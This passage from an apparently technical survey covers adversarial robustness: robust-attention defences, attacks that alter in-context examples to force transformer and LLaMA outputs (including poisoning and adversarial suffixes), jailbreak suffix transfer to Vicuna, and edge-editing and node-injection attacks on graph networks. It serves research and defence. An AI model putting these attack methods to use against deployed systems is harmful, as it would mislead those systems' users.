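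The defence has larger side effects on text generation. Shen and colleagues used BLEU, a measure of overlap with a maximum of 1, to compare the T5 model's translations with those it produced from clean text without the defence. For English to French, the defence raised the average score under attack only from 0.475 to 0.505, but lowered the score on clean text from 1 to 0.82. The drop on clean text was much larger than the gain under attack, although a different translation isn't necessarily a worse one.

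Shen and colleagues state that dynamic attention is also effective against adaptive attacks. The direct attacks in the table partly test this claim because they search on the defended model, and dynamic attention protected only weakly against them. An attacker who also averaged the model's scores over several runs could remove some of the noise that makes the search harder.

### Replacing the weighted average

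Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, leave the attention weights alone and change how the head combines the values. The usual output, Σ a_j v_j, is also the point z that minimises

Σ a_j ‖v_j − z‖²

Squaring makes distant values count heavily, so one extreme value can pull the output a long way. Statisticians have long dealt with such outliers by using penalties that grow more slowly. The penalty that worked best for BERT stops growing at a distance γ. The defence starts from the ordinary average and repeats two steps, usually three times:

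w_j = max(1/‖v_j − z‖ − 1/γ, 0)

new z = Σ a_j w_j v_j / Σ a_j w_j

Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 10 and the attention weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Their ordinary average is 2.4. With γ = 4, the factors w are 0.17, 0.46 and 0, so the outlier drops out and the new average is 0.74.

If the outlier also has most of the attention, the estimator discards the ordinary values instead. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the average starts at 6.2. The two ordinary values are more than 4 away, so they drop out and the output becomes 10. The estimator protects against an extreme value when its token has a minority of the weight. In the 100-token example, an attacker's token passes half of the weight at a score of about 4.6, and beyond that the defence can make the output worse.

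The defence helped against word substitutions without retraining, which suggests that they seldom go that far. The table shows percentage accuracy on AG's News.

| Model | No attack | TextFooler | No attack, defended | TextFooler, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2 | 19.7 | 93.2 | 39.2 |
| ALBERT | 93.0 | 20.6 | 93.8 | 48.9 |
| DistilBERT | 93.5 | 13.2 | 93.9 | 29.3 |
| RoBERTa | 93.4 | 13.0 | 93.7 | 24.4 |

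Adversarial training on TextFooler's examples did slightly better for BERT, at 42.1%, and the two methods together reached 56.8%. Three repetitions increased the running time per text from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

The image results look even better but need more caution. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised a vision transformer's accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255 from 0.3% to 33.4%, while clean accuracy stayed above 98%. The 33.4% is unusually high for a network with no adversarial training, and it may partly reflect PGD failing to find adversarial examples that exist. The attack took only seven steps, and the factor w is zero for distant values, which can leave PGD with little gradient to follow. This doubt doesn't apply to the TextFooler results, because TextFooler uses no gradients.

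Hou and colleagues ran some attacks that they call adaptive, meaning that they searched for them directly on the defended model. In one, PGD changed the edges of a citation graph with a budget of 40%, and the defence raised a graph attention network's accuracy from 56.7% to 66.5%. They also tested jailbreaks, in which a string added to a harmful request makes a language model comply. With one setting of the defence, strings computed on the undefended chatbot Vicuna succeeded only 1.8% of the time, but this was a transfer attack rather than an adaptive one. A more demanding test would exploit the estimator's rule by searching for tokens whose values stay within γ of the average or whose weight exceeds one half.

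## Forcing answers from transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", and then label a new review. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights stay the same, so an attacker can change the answer by altering only the examples. Much of the theory concerns linear regression, which is simple enough that researchers can calculate exactly how one altered example changes the prediction.

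### One gradient step inside an attention layer

In this task, the prompt contains pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_M, y_M) and a query x_query. Every label is y_i = w · x_i, where the hidden weights w differ from prompt to prompt, and the model has to predict w · x_query. Gradient descent could find w from the pairs. It starts from the guess w = 0 and takes a step that lowers the error (1/2M) Σ (w · x_i − y_i)². With a step size of 1, the first step gives

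w = (1/M) Σ y_i x_i

so the prediction for the query is

prediction = (1/M) Σ y_i (x_i · x_query)

An attention layer without softmax can compute this sum directly. The score of example i is x_i · x_query and its value is y_i. The layer multiplies each score by its value, adds up the products and divides by M. Earlier work showed that a one-layer linear transformer trained on many random regression tasks learns nearly this rule, except that a learned matrix W transforms x_query before the dot product.

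For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the query is 1. Each pair contributes 2, so the prediction, which is the average contribution, is 2, the correct answer. An attacker who wants the answer −10 needs the four contributions to add up to −40. Three untouched pairs contribute 6, so the remaining pair has to contribute −46. The attacker can achieve this by changing one of the (1, 2) pairs to either (1, −46) or (−23, 2).

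Without softmax to cap each token's weight, one large product can outweigh any number of ordinary ones.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, prove that the attack works in general. For any prompt and any target, replacing one pair is enough to make the one-layer linear transformer output exactly that target. The attacker can draw x_adv from the same distribution as the other examples and solve for the label:

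y_adv = (M × target − Σ y_i x_i · W x_query) / (x_adv · W x_query)

where the sum covers the untouched pairs. Alternatively, the attacker can choose any non-zero label and solve for the features. The attack fails only in cases with probability zero, such as an x_adv exactly perpendicular to W x_query. The result holds at every stage of training, for an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and a particular starting point.

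The theorem limits the number of altered pairs but not the size of the change, which has to grow with the number of examples. Suppose there are 40 examples with 20 features each, and the features and hidden weights all come from a standard normal distribution. Labels and feature vectors both have a typical size of about 4.5. Under the one-step rule, an attacker who alters one typical label has to change it by about 40, or nine times its usual size, to move the prediction by 4.5. An attacker who alters the features instead needs a change only about twice as long as a typical feature vector, because the change can point in the direction of the query.

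Anwar and colleagues trace the weakness to the learned algorithm, which cannot recognise and discard outliers. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method for linear regression, has the same weakness.

### Attacks on GPT-2-style transformers

Anwar and colleagues then attacked standard transformers with softmax attention and the GPT-2 architecture, which they had trained from scratch on regression tasks with 20 features and 40 examples. Their main model had 8 layers and 6.4 million parameters. The attack picks some pairs at random and alters numbers in them over 100 gradient steps to move the prediction towards the answer that an unrelated set of hidden weights would give. As in the theorem, there is no limit on the size of the altered numbers.

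Changing the features of one pair was enough to bring the prediction very close to the target, but label attacks usually needed several pairs. The gradient search used to find the attacks may explain part of this difference. In least squares, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so changing one label can almost always force any target. But when Anwar and colleagues attacked least squares with the same kind of search, it still did much worse with one label than with one feature vector. The transformers may therefore be more vulnerable to single-label attacks than the experiment suggests.

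Longer prompts improved robustness when the number of altered pairs stayed the same, but not when their proportion did. The one-step rule behaves the same way, since each example contributes 1/M of the total. Increasing the number of layers, which ranged from 2 to 16, did not consistently improve robustness.

Adversarial training was more effective. Models trained against attacks on three pairs also resisted attacks on seven, especially when the attacks changed features. A further 100,000 training steps on attacked prompts protected an already trained model about as well as 500,000 such steps from the start. Training against label attacks moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training against feature attacks reduced it only slightly. Training on one type of attack gave only modest protection against the other.

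The models may have learned to give less weight to examples that disagree with the rest, but Anwar and colleagues did not examine how the trained models resist the attack. The protection held against test attacks of 100 gradient steps, even though the attacks used in training took only 5.

Adversarial training can also protect the query. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) considers only attackers who alter the query and leave the examples clean. After adversarial training on many classification tasks, a linear transformer with enough layers can approach the lowest possible error under this attack on a new task, without seeing any attacked examples from it. Ordinary training can't achieve this even with unlimited data. One layer is enough if the features are independent and have equal variance, but features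 with many different variances can require more.

### What failed transfers reveal about the learned algorithm

If two models use the same algorithm, values that force a particular answer from one should force it from the other. Anwar and colleagues used this idea to test claims that GPT-2-style transformers solve regression by taking one gradient step or by computing least squares.

They first computed attacks with the theorem's formulas. These made trained one-layer linear transformers output the target. On the GPT-2-style models, the attacks made predictions badly wrong but did not produce the target, so they transferred only as untargeted attacks. This is good evidence that the GPT-2-style models do something other than a single gradient step.

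The comparison with least squares is harder to interpret. With 40 noiseless examples and 20 unknown weights, least squares finds the hidden weights exactly, so any accurate model will agree with it on ordinary prompts, whatever its method. On attacked prompts, the transformers' predictions differed more from those of least squares as the target got further from the correct answer. This difference was much larger when Anwar and colleagues computed the attack on a transformer than when they computed it on least squares. The transformers therefore seem to share some weaknesses with least squares and to have others of their own.

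Attacks also transferred poorly between some transformers that differed only in their random training seed. They transferred well across seeds for models with 3 or 6 layers but less well as the number of layers grew, even though the larger models performed about equally well on clean prompts.

Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger transformers trained from different seeds may learn different algorithms, but acknowledge that the models could instead implement the same algorithm in different ways. The altered values may also lie far outside the training data, where two networks that approximate the same algorithm can make different errors. The models behave differently under attack, but identifying their algorithms would require looking at the computation inside each network.

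### Misleading a model with correct examples

An attacker can sometimes force a wrong answer using only true sentences. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-2 completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis", but switches to "basketball" after enough repetitions of "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball." The 12-layer GPT-2 model switched after 2 repetitions, the 24-layer model after 8 and the 36-layer model after 11. Deeper models also needed more repetitions on average across four types of question. But the deeper GPT-2 models are also wider, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

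Li and colleagues model this context hijacking as linear classification, in which the label is the sign of w · x, +1 or −1. The attacker moves the query to the boundary between the two classes, gives it the opposite label and repeats this example N times. An example just across the boundary has the opposite label, so the examples are correct but misleading.

The theory treats a linear transformer with L layers as L steps of gradient descent, starting from weights that represent what the model learned about typical tasks in training. Li and colleagues show that the best step size for ordinary prompts is proportional to 1/(nL), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples per training prompt. A deeper model therefore takes more but smaller steps.

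To see why this helps, suppose that the label is the sign of the first feature and the query is (0.5, 1), so the correct label is +1. The attacker repeats the example (0, 1) with label −1. With remembered weights of (1, 0), the query starts with a score of 0.5. Each gradient step moves the second weight towards −1 and leaves the first alone. If there are just enough repetitions for a one-layer model to cover 60% of that distance, an L-layer model covers 60%/L of the remaining distance at each step:

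| Layers | Second weight after the last step | Score of the query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.10 | wrong |
| 2 | −0.51 | −0.01 | wrong |
| 4 | −0.48 | +0.02 | correct |
| 8 | −0.46 | +0.04 | correct |
| Unlimited | −0.45 | +0.05 | correct |

Depth helps here because later steps respond to a smaller remaining error, but most of the gain comes from the first few layers. The upper bound on the error rate that Li and colleagues prove has the same form:

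error ≤ c_1 − c_2 (1 − a/L)^L

where c_1 and c_2 are positive constants, and a grows with the number of misleading examples and shrinks with the length of the training prompts. As L increases, the power rises towards e^(−a), so the bound improves and then levels off. In their experiments, linear transformers fell to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, once the prompt contained enough misleading examples. The fall was slower for deeper models and for models trained on longer prompts.

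This is compatible with Anwar and colleagues' finding that depth gave no consistent gain, because their attacker can write any number into the prompt and optimises it against the model, whereas Li and colleagues' examples have fixed values. If the label in the example above could be −2 instead of −1, even a model with unlimited layers would score the query at −0.40 and answer wrongly. Li and colleagues' models can also fall back on what they memorised, which is useful because the hidden weights cluster around a common direction. In Anwar and colleagues' regression tasks, the hidden weights average to zero, so a model that ignored the examples would have no useful guess.

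### Altered examples in real language models

An attacker working with text can only choose among existing tokens, so there is no direct equivalent of the label −46, but changing the examples can still mislead real language models. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) altered characters and words in the examples while keeping each example similar to the original. They left the query unchanged and used only the model's output scores. On DBpedia, a topic classification dataset, the attack's success rate against LLaMA-7B was 59.4% with one example, 91.3% with four and 97.7% with eight.

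The attacker could alter every example, so it had more text to work with in longer prompts, and the increase doesn't mean that longer prompts are inherently less safe. But going by the regression results, robustness should have stayed about the same for the same altered proportion, so the linear case doesn't predict the increase.

In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) used gradients to find a short suffix for each example in the prompt. As in the single-pair theorem, the aim was to force a chosen answer, here "positive", whatever the query. The accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B on negative film reviews fell from 81.0% to 0.0% with eight examples, but only from 86.0% to 73.4% with two.

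The linear rule is a poor guide to how labels affect language models. Under that rule, examples with random labels carry no information about the task. But in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), random labels reduced Llama2-7B's accuracy on film-review sentences only from 88.6% to 82.1%. The model had presumably already learned to recognize a positive review. Labels mattered more on other tasks, such as classifying emotions in tweets, where accuracy fell from 73.1% to 43.6%.

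He et al. replaced up to five words per example with near-synonyms while keeping the correct labels, which reduced accuracy on the film-review sentences to 18.5%. They chose the synonyms to change the model's internal vectors as much as possible in every layer, without knowing the query. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the model must have either reversed many labels or answered with something that wasn't a label, but the accuracy figures don't distinguish between the two. Synonyms chosen using Llama2-7B also lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 4 to 16 points across five datasets.

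Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue that robustness to altered tasks grows with the square root of the size of an attention head. Their analysis covers one-layer linear attention, and the square root comes from an assumption about scaling in the proof. They also flipped example labels in prompts to 21 language models and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. That share was 30% for a 12-layer Cerebras model and only 20% for a 24-layer one, so depth did not reliably help here either.

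Some of Zhang and colleagues' results are hard to interpret. They report that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters tolerated 60% flipped labels, although they describe testing only up to 50%. A model that relied on the examples should fail when most labels are wrong, so a high tolerance may mean that the model is ignoring the examples. They acknowledge that their theory is most likely to fail in the step from linear to softmax attention.

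Adding clean examples can weaken an attack, as the one-step rule would suggest, because a smaller share of the examples is then altered. When Zhou and colleagues placed clean examples before the altered ones, the accuracy of the language model OPT-6.7b on negative reviews rose from 2.0% to 56.0%, compared with 93.8% without an attack. Another defence, tested by He and colleagues, has GPT-4 paraphrase the altered examples. This raised Llama2-7B's accuracy on film-review sentences from 20.4% to 80.2% against adversarial suffixes. It helped less against attacks that used synonyms, which a paraphrase is more likely to keep, raising accuracy from 18.5% to 52.1%.

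## Changing edges and adding nodes in graph neural networks

A graph neural network averages over a node's neighbours, much as the one-step regression rule makes a prediction by averaging over the examples in the prompt. An attacker who adds or deletes edges changes which nodes are included in the average.

### Outvoting a node's neighbours

Suppose that every node has a single feature, +1 or −1, and that a network predicts a node's class from the sign of the average over the node and its neighbours. Take a node with the feature +1 and k neighbours that also have +1. If an attacker links it to m nodes with −1, the result is

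average = (1 + k − m) / (1 + k + m)

which turns negative once m exceeds k + 1. A node with two like neighbours flips after 4 hostile edges, and a node with twenty flips after 22. The attacker changes no features at all, because each new edge brings in a feature that another node already has.

A graph convolution divides each neighbour's contribution by the square root of that neighbour's number of connections, so hostile nodes with few connections count for more. If the two neighbours similar to the target have 16 connections each and the hostile nodes have 4 each (including each node's connection to itself), the attacker needs only two hostile edges instead of four.

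With two layers, the attacker can also flip the target's prediction without changing the target's own edges. Suppose the target's two neighbours have no other edges, and the hostile nodes belong to a large group of −1 nodes. Under plain averaging, an attacker needs three hostile edges if they attach directly to the target, but 13 if they can attach only to the two neighbours.

### Greedy edits around one target

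Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, call these direct and influencer attacks. Their algorithm, Nettack, can carry out both without access to the network under attack. It trains a stand-in, a two-layer graph convolution without the non-linear step, which computes the class scores of all nodes as

scores = Â² X W

Here X holds the features, W the learned weights and Â the edges, scaled by the numbers of connections. Multiplying by Â twice carries features two steps along the graph. The attack on a chosen node then runs as follows:

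1. For every allowed edge change, compute how far the best wrong class would lead the current class in the target's scores.
2. Do the same for every allowed feature change, such as adding a word to a paper's abstract.
3. Make the one change that gives the largest lead, and repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Train the real network on the altered graph.

Changing one edge affects few entries of Â², so Nettack can quickly compute the exact new scores instead of estimating them from a gradient. Gradient estimates can be poor because adding a whole edge is a large step. In the averaging example with two like neighbours, the estimated drop in the average from the first hostile edge is 0.67, but the actual drop is only 0.5. Zügner and colleagues found edges for which the gradient had the wrong sign.

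The budget was the target's number of edges plus 2, which is what the averaging example requires. The table shows the percentage of targets that a graph convolutional network still classified correctly after training on the altered graph. Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation networks, and PolBlogs links political blogs. The influencer attack made its changes at five random neighbours of the target.

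| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Random edges to nodes of other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| FGSM, adapted to whole edges | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Nettack, influencer | 67 | 62 | 86 |

On the citation networks, FGSM did almost as much damage as Nettack, so Nettack's exact scores added little there. On PolBlogs, FGSM did slightly less damage than random edges. The altered Cora-ML graph also reduced DeepWalk's accuracy on the targets from 82% to 2%. DeepWalk learns from random walks along the edges and ignores features.

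Even among targets with at least 100 edges, only 5% survived the attack, compared with 0.3% of those with one to five. However, the attacker was allowed more changes for targets with more edges, and could make over 100 for the best-connected nodes. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that the number of changes needed usually rises in proportion to the target's number of edges.

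### Poisoning the whole graph

Nettack chooses its edits for fixed weights, on the assumption that they will still work after training. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduces Metattack, which accounts for training when choosing edits and is designed to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

Training starts from weights θ_0 and repeats the step

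θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α × (gradient of the training loss)

where α is the learning rate. The training loss depends on the graph, and therefore so do the final weights θ_T. If a is the table entry for one possible edge, the attacker's loss L after training changes with a at the rate

dL/da = ∂L/∂a + (∂L/∂θ_T) × (dθ_T/da)

The first term is the edge's effect on the predictions if the weights stay fixed. An evasion attack needs only this term. The second term is the edge's effect through the weights the network learns. To compute the second term, Metattack unrolls all the training steps (100 in the main experiments) and backpropagates through them, much as one backpropagates through an unfolded recurrent network.

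Like Nettack, Metattack uses a stand-in model. It predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes, since the attacker doesn't know the true ones, and tries to make the trained model disagree with these predictions. When scoring an existing edge, it reverses the gradient's sign, because deleting the edge lowers its adjacency matrix entry, a. It then changes the edge with the highest score, retrains the model from scratch and repeats.

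The graph convolutional network had the following percentage accuracy with 5% of the edges changed. DICE is a baseline that uses all the true labels to randomly delete edges between nodes of the same class and add edges between nodes of different classes.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 71.5 | 93.6 |
| DICE | 82.0 | 71.1 | 88.8 |
| Metattack | 75.5 | 65.4 | 77.5 |

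On Cora-ML, the attacker can make about 400 changes, and the 7.9-point drop in accuracy means the network misclassifies about 200 more papers. On Citeseer, the attacked network did worse than a simple classifier that ignores the citations.

Poisoning a graph lowers accuracy mainly through the weights the network learns from it. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML and tested weights learned from the clean and poisoned graphs. Weights from the clean graph were 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one, while weights from the poisoned graph were only 52% accurate on the clean one. The same edits would therefore make a poor evasion attack.

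About 80% of Metattack's changes were edge insertions, mostly between nodes of different classes. DICE also adds edges between classes but did far less damage, so this pattern alone can't explain Metattack's greater effect. Zügner and Günnemann leave open what makes the edges Metattack chooses so harmful.

### Relaxed edges and random blocks

Nettack and Metattack never undo an earlier change, even if a later one makes it useless. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by using projected gradient descent (PGD) to adjust all possible changes at once. Every pair of nodes gets a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the attacker adds the missing edge or deletes the existing one. For values between 0 and 1, the network computes with a fraction of an edge.

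After each gradient step, the projection subtracts the same amount μ from every s and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. If the clipped values would add up to no more than the budget without the subtraction, μ is 0. Otherwise, μ is the amount that makes them add up to exactly the budget. For example, suppose three possible changes have the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the budget is one change. The sum is 1.8, so μ is about 0.27 and the new values are about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03.

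At the end, the attack treats these values as probabilities. It draws many sets of whole changes, discards those that exceed the budget and keeps the most damaging of the rest. This step can weaken the attack, because a network may react differently to half an edge than to a whole one or none. In a graph transformer, the positional encodings also need a relaxed form.

In the test by Hou and colleagues described earlier, PGD with a budget of 40% of the edges reduced an undefended graph attention network's accuracy to 56.7%. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that PGD was the strongest of their evasion attacks on whole graphs. They also combined PGD with Metattack's method of computing gradients through the training process. The combined attack, Meta-PGD, often did more damage than Metattack.

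The choice of loss also affects how well an attack works. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps rising as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an attack that maximises it can waste edge changes on nodes that are already misclassified. Mujkanovic and colleagues mostly use losses based on the margin between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, including one that levels off once a node is clearly misclassified.

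PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 3.9 million pairs, which is manageable. A graph with 660,000 nodes has about 218 billion pairs, and storing the numbers alone would take about 870 gigabytes at four bytes each.

PRBCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent), which Simon Geisler and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the search feasible on such graphs. It draws a random block of, say, a million node pairs and runs the same gradient and projection steps only on those. It periodically keeps the pairs with large values and replaces the others with new random ones. Memory use therefore depends on the size of the block and the number of existing edges. The attack never examines most pairs, but many different sets of edges can cause similar damage, so it doesn't have to find the best one.

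### Adding new nodes

An attacker often can't edit other people's connections but can open new accounts or publish new pages. Node injection adds these to the graph as new nodes and links them to existing ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, describes an early version, NIPA, which poisons the training data. NIPA adds unconnected nodes, then uses reinforcement learning to choose their edges and labels one step at a time.

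The attacker also chooses the new nodes' features. In the averaging example, a single new node with the feature −4 would outweigh a node and its two like neighbours. A budget for injection therefore has to limit the features as well as the number of nodes and edges.

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets such limits and tests many attacks and defences under the same rules. The attacker sees the graph but not the model, and acts only after training. The model does not see the test nodes during training, so a defender can't remember which nodes are genuine. The benchmark's five graphs range from 2,680 to 659,574 nodes.

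The next table gives percentage accuracy on the largest graph, a network of academic papers. SPEIT and TDGIA are injection attacks that optimise the new nodes' features on a stand-in model. TDGIA also searches the graph for weak places to attach the new nodes. Layer normalisation rescales each node's vector between layers, and R-GCN is a graph convolution that gives less weight to uncertain features.

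| Model | No attack | Random injection | SPEIT | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 68.0 | 66.2 | 63.6 | 56.6 |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 68.5 | 67.5 | 64.0 | 59.7 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 67.9 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| R-GCN | 65.9 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 62.0 |

Accuracy fell most on poorly connected nodes. Zheng and colleagues divided the test nodes into three groups by number of connections. TDGIA lowered the undefended attention network's accuracy from 59.9% to 42.4% in the lowest group, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% in the highest.

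Adversarial training almost eliminated the damage, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the attackers had to compute their added nodes on a substitute model and then transfer them to the defended one. An attacker with access to the defended model's gradients might do much better, which the benchmark doesn't test. The ranking of models also changed from one graph to another.

### Defences under adaptive attacks

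Mujkanovic and colleagues reviewed 49 published defences and found that hardly any of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. The usual test reuses edge changes computed against an undefended graph convolutional network. They chose seven well-known defences before running any experiments and built adaptive attacks against each.

| Defence | How it works | How the attack adapts |
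|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes that share few features | Considers only edges that the filter would keep |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the main patterns in the table of edges | Prefers edges that fit these patterns |
| GNNGuard | Removes or weakens edges between dissimilar nodes | Lets the gradient reach edges below the cut-off |
| R-GCN | Gives less weight to uncertain features | Follows the defended network's own gradient |
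| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph during training | Attacks several trained copies and omits a costly part of the training loss |
| GRAND | Trains on copies with some nodes' features removed | Repeats the same random choices in every search step |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a soft median | Computes distances to all nodes, so that every possible edge has a gradient |

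Transferred attacks can be misleading tests of a defence. SVD-GCN looked robust to Nettack because it simplifies the graph, which removes most of the edges Nettack adds. Edges to nodes that already have many connections tend to survive, and an attack that favoured them reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24% by changing 2% of the edges. The first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop, and the one on Jaccard-GCN took half an hour.

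Adaptive attacks lowered the measured robustness of all seven defences by 40% on average, a relative drop rather than 40 points of accuracy. For attacks on the whole graph, Mujkanovic and colleagues measure robustness by plotting accuracy against the attack budget and taking the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network, even though the researchers had tuned nearly all seven for robustness. They had tuned the undefended network too. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their developers had reported.

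The averaging example suggests why using a median instead gives limited gains. A few extreme features have little effect on a median, but when every feature is +1 or −1, the median changes sign after the same number of adversarial edges as the average does.

These experiments used two citation networks with fewer than 2,500 nodes each and left out adversarial training, the most successful defence in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. Xu and colleagues report that adversarial training makes graph networks more robust to edge changes without lowering clean accuracy. Mujkanovic and colleagues consider the question unsettled because they attribute the gains so far to additional techniques, such as training on the network's own predicted labels.

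### Whether the old label is still right

When an attacker gives a node more neighbours from another class than from its own, changing the node's label can be the best guess from the available data. In Cora-ML, about 80% of the edges join papers in the same class. If there were only two equally common classes, each neighbour from the node's original class would multiply the odds of the old label by four, and each neighbour from the other class would divide them by four. With two neighbours from the original class and four from the other, the edges would give odds of 16 to 1 for the new label. A good classifier should then switch unless the node's own features favour the old label more strongly than that.

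The old label may still be true, since a false citation doesn't change what a paper is about. But the attack then resembles the grey squares in the first section, where the budget let the attacker remove the information any classifier would need. Nettack's budget, the target node's number of edges plus two, is large enough for this, so its near-total success is weak evidence of a flaw specific to graph convolutions. Metattack's 5% budget is more modest for the graph as a whole, but it doesn't limit how many changes affect one node.

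People can judge whether an altered sentence has kept its meaning, but they can't check a graph with thousands of nodes by eye. Zügner and colleagues therefore used two tests to keep the changes made by their attack, Nettack, unnoticeable. The first is a statistical test that compares the number of connections per node before and after the attack, and rejects a change if the two distributions differ measurably. The second is a fixed rule that allows a new word in a paper's abstract only if it often occurs with the words already there. Without the second test, Nettack added words such as "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models. Nettack still succeeded with both tests in place.

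Neither test checks the label. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that the distribution of connections describes the whole graph and has no clear relation to any one node's class. An attacker could surround a paper with misleading neighbours and keep the distribution almost unchanged by deleting edges elsewhere. Zügner and Günnemann also found that the distribution test hardly weakened Metattack, so Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped it and limited only the number of changed edges.

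Their comparison with a network that ignores edges gives a more useful limit on the attack budget. Once the attacked network is less accurate than that one, the defender would be better off discarding the edges, and testing larger budgets reveals little more. Metattack had already passed a similar limit on Citeseer at 5%. The limit is based on average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a particular node's label is still the best guess.

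### Newer studies and richer text features

Recent work still relies on the older attacks. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) uses Metattack, Nettack and random edits to examine how robustness depends on the graph, the architecture and the size of the network. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) attacks models that predict missing edges, using gradients computed through training.

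Results on Cora-ML may not carry over to graphs whose node features come from a language model, because Cora-ML's features record only which words appear in each abstract. Under the assumptions of the two-class calculation, a node with two neighbours of its own class should switch class after three hostile edges if its text is uninformative, but only after six if its text favours the correct class by 100 to 1. Better text features could therefore make edge attacks require more edges, if the network learns to rely on those features. They would also give an attacker who can edit the text a reason to try word substitutions instead.

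## Attacks on graph transformers

In a two-layer graph convolutional network, a node receives information only from nodes within two steps. Graph transformers remove this limit by letting every node attend to every other node, whether or not an edge joins them. Attention by itself ignores edges, so most graph transformers rely on positional encodings for the graph's structure. An attacker who adds an edge changes these encodings, often for many nodes.

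### How edges enter the attention

Graphormer uses shortest paths. It learns one number b for each distance and adds it to the attention score:

score of node j for node i = q_i · k_j / √d + b_distance(i, j)

Graphormer adds a learned bias, b, to the attention score between two nodes, based on the length of the shortest path between them. If b is 1.0 for neighbours and 0 for nodes three steps away, a neighbour gets about 2.7 times as much weight as a node three steps away whose key matches the query equally well. Graphormer also adds a learned vector to each node's features based on how many connections the node has. One new edge between two distant parts of a graph shortens the paths between many pairs of nodes, which changes their attention weights in every layer.

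GRIT encodes the probability that a random walk starting at one node is at another node after a given number of steps.

SAN and GPS use the spectrum of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where A records the edges as zeros and ones, and D holds each node's number of connections. An eigenvector u of this matrix satisfies L u = λ u for some number λ, its eigenvalue, and has one entry per node. In the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, nodes in the same densely connected group tend to have similar entries, so the entries work as rough coordinates. SAN also uses two attention mechanisms with separate weights, one for pairs of nodes joined by an edge and one for all other pairs. GPS combines global attention with ordinary message passing.

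Polynormer has no positional encodings. Its first layers let each node attend only to its neighbours, and later layers use global attention.

### Why the usual edge attacks fail

Gradient attacks such as PRBCD let an edge take values between 0 and 1 during the search. A graph convolution can use these values as edge weights, but Graphormer learns a separate attention bias for each whole-number shortest-path distance and has none for a distance of 2.5. Rounding to the nearest whole number doesn't help, because a small change in an edge then usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. SAN has a similar problem because it chooses between two attention mechanisms according to whether an edge exists, with no option in between.

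Eigenvectors cause a further problem because they are not unique. Reversing all the signs of an eigenvector gives another valid eigenvector, so the software's choice is arbitrary. If two eigenvalues are equal, there are infinitely many valid choices, and a tiny change to the matrix can change the encoding sharply. For example, every nonzero vector is an eigenvector of the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so a program might return (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the second diagonal entry increases even slightly, the only eigenvectors left are those along (1, 0) and (0, 1).

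An attacker could instead compute edge changes on a graph convolutional network and transfer them to the transformer. But tests that don't adapt the attack to the model tend to overstate its robustness, as Mujkanovic and colleagues showed for defended networks.

Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxing Graph Transformers for Adversarial Attacks*, built the first adaptive attacks on Graphormer, GRIT and SAN. The longer version of their study, *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2025), adds GPS and Polynormer. They replace each troublesome component with a continuous relaxation that follows three principles:

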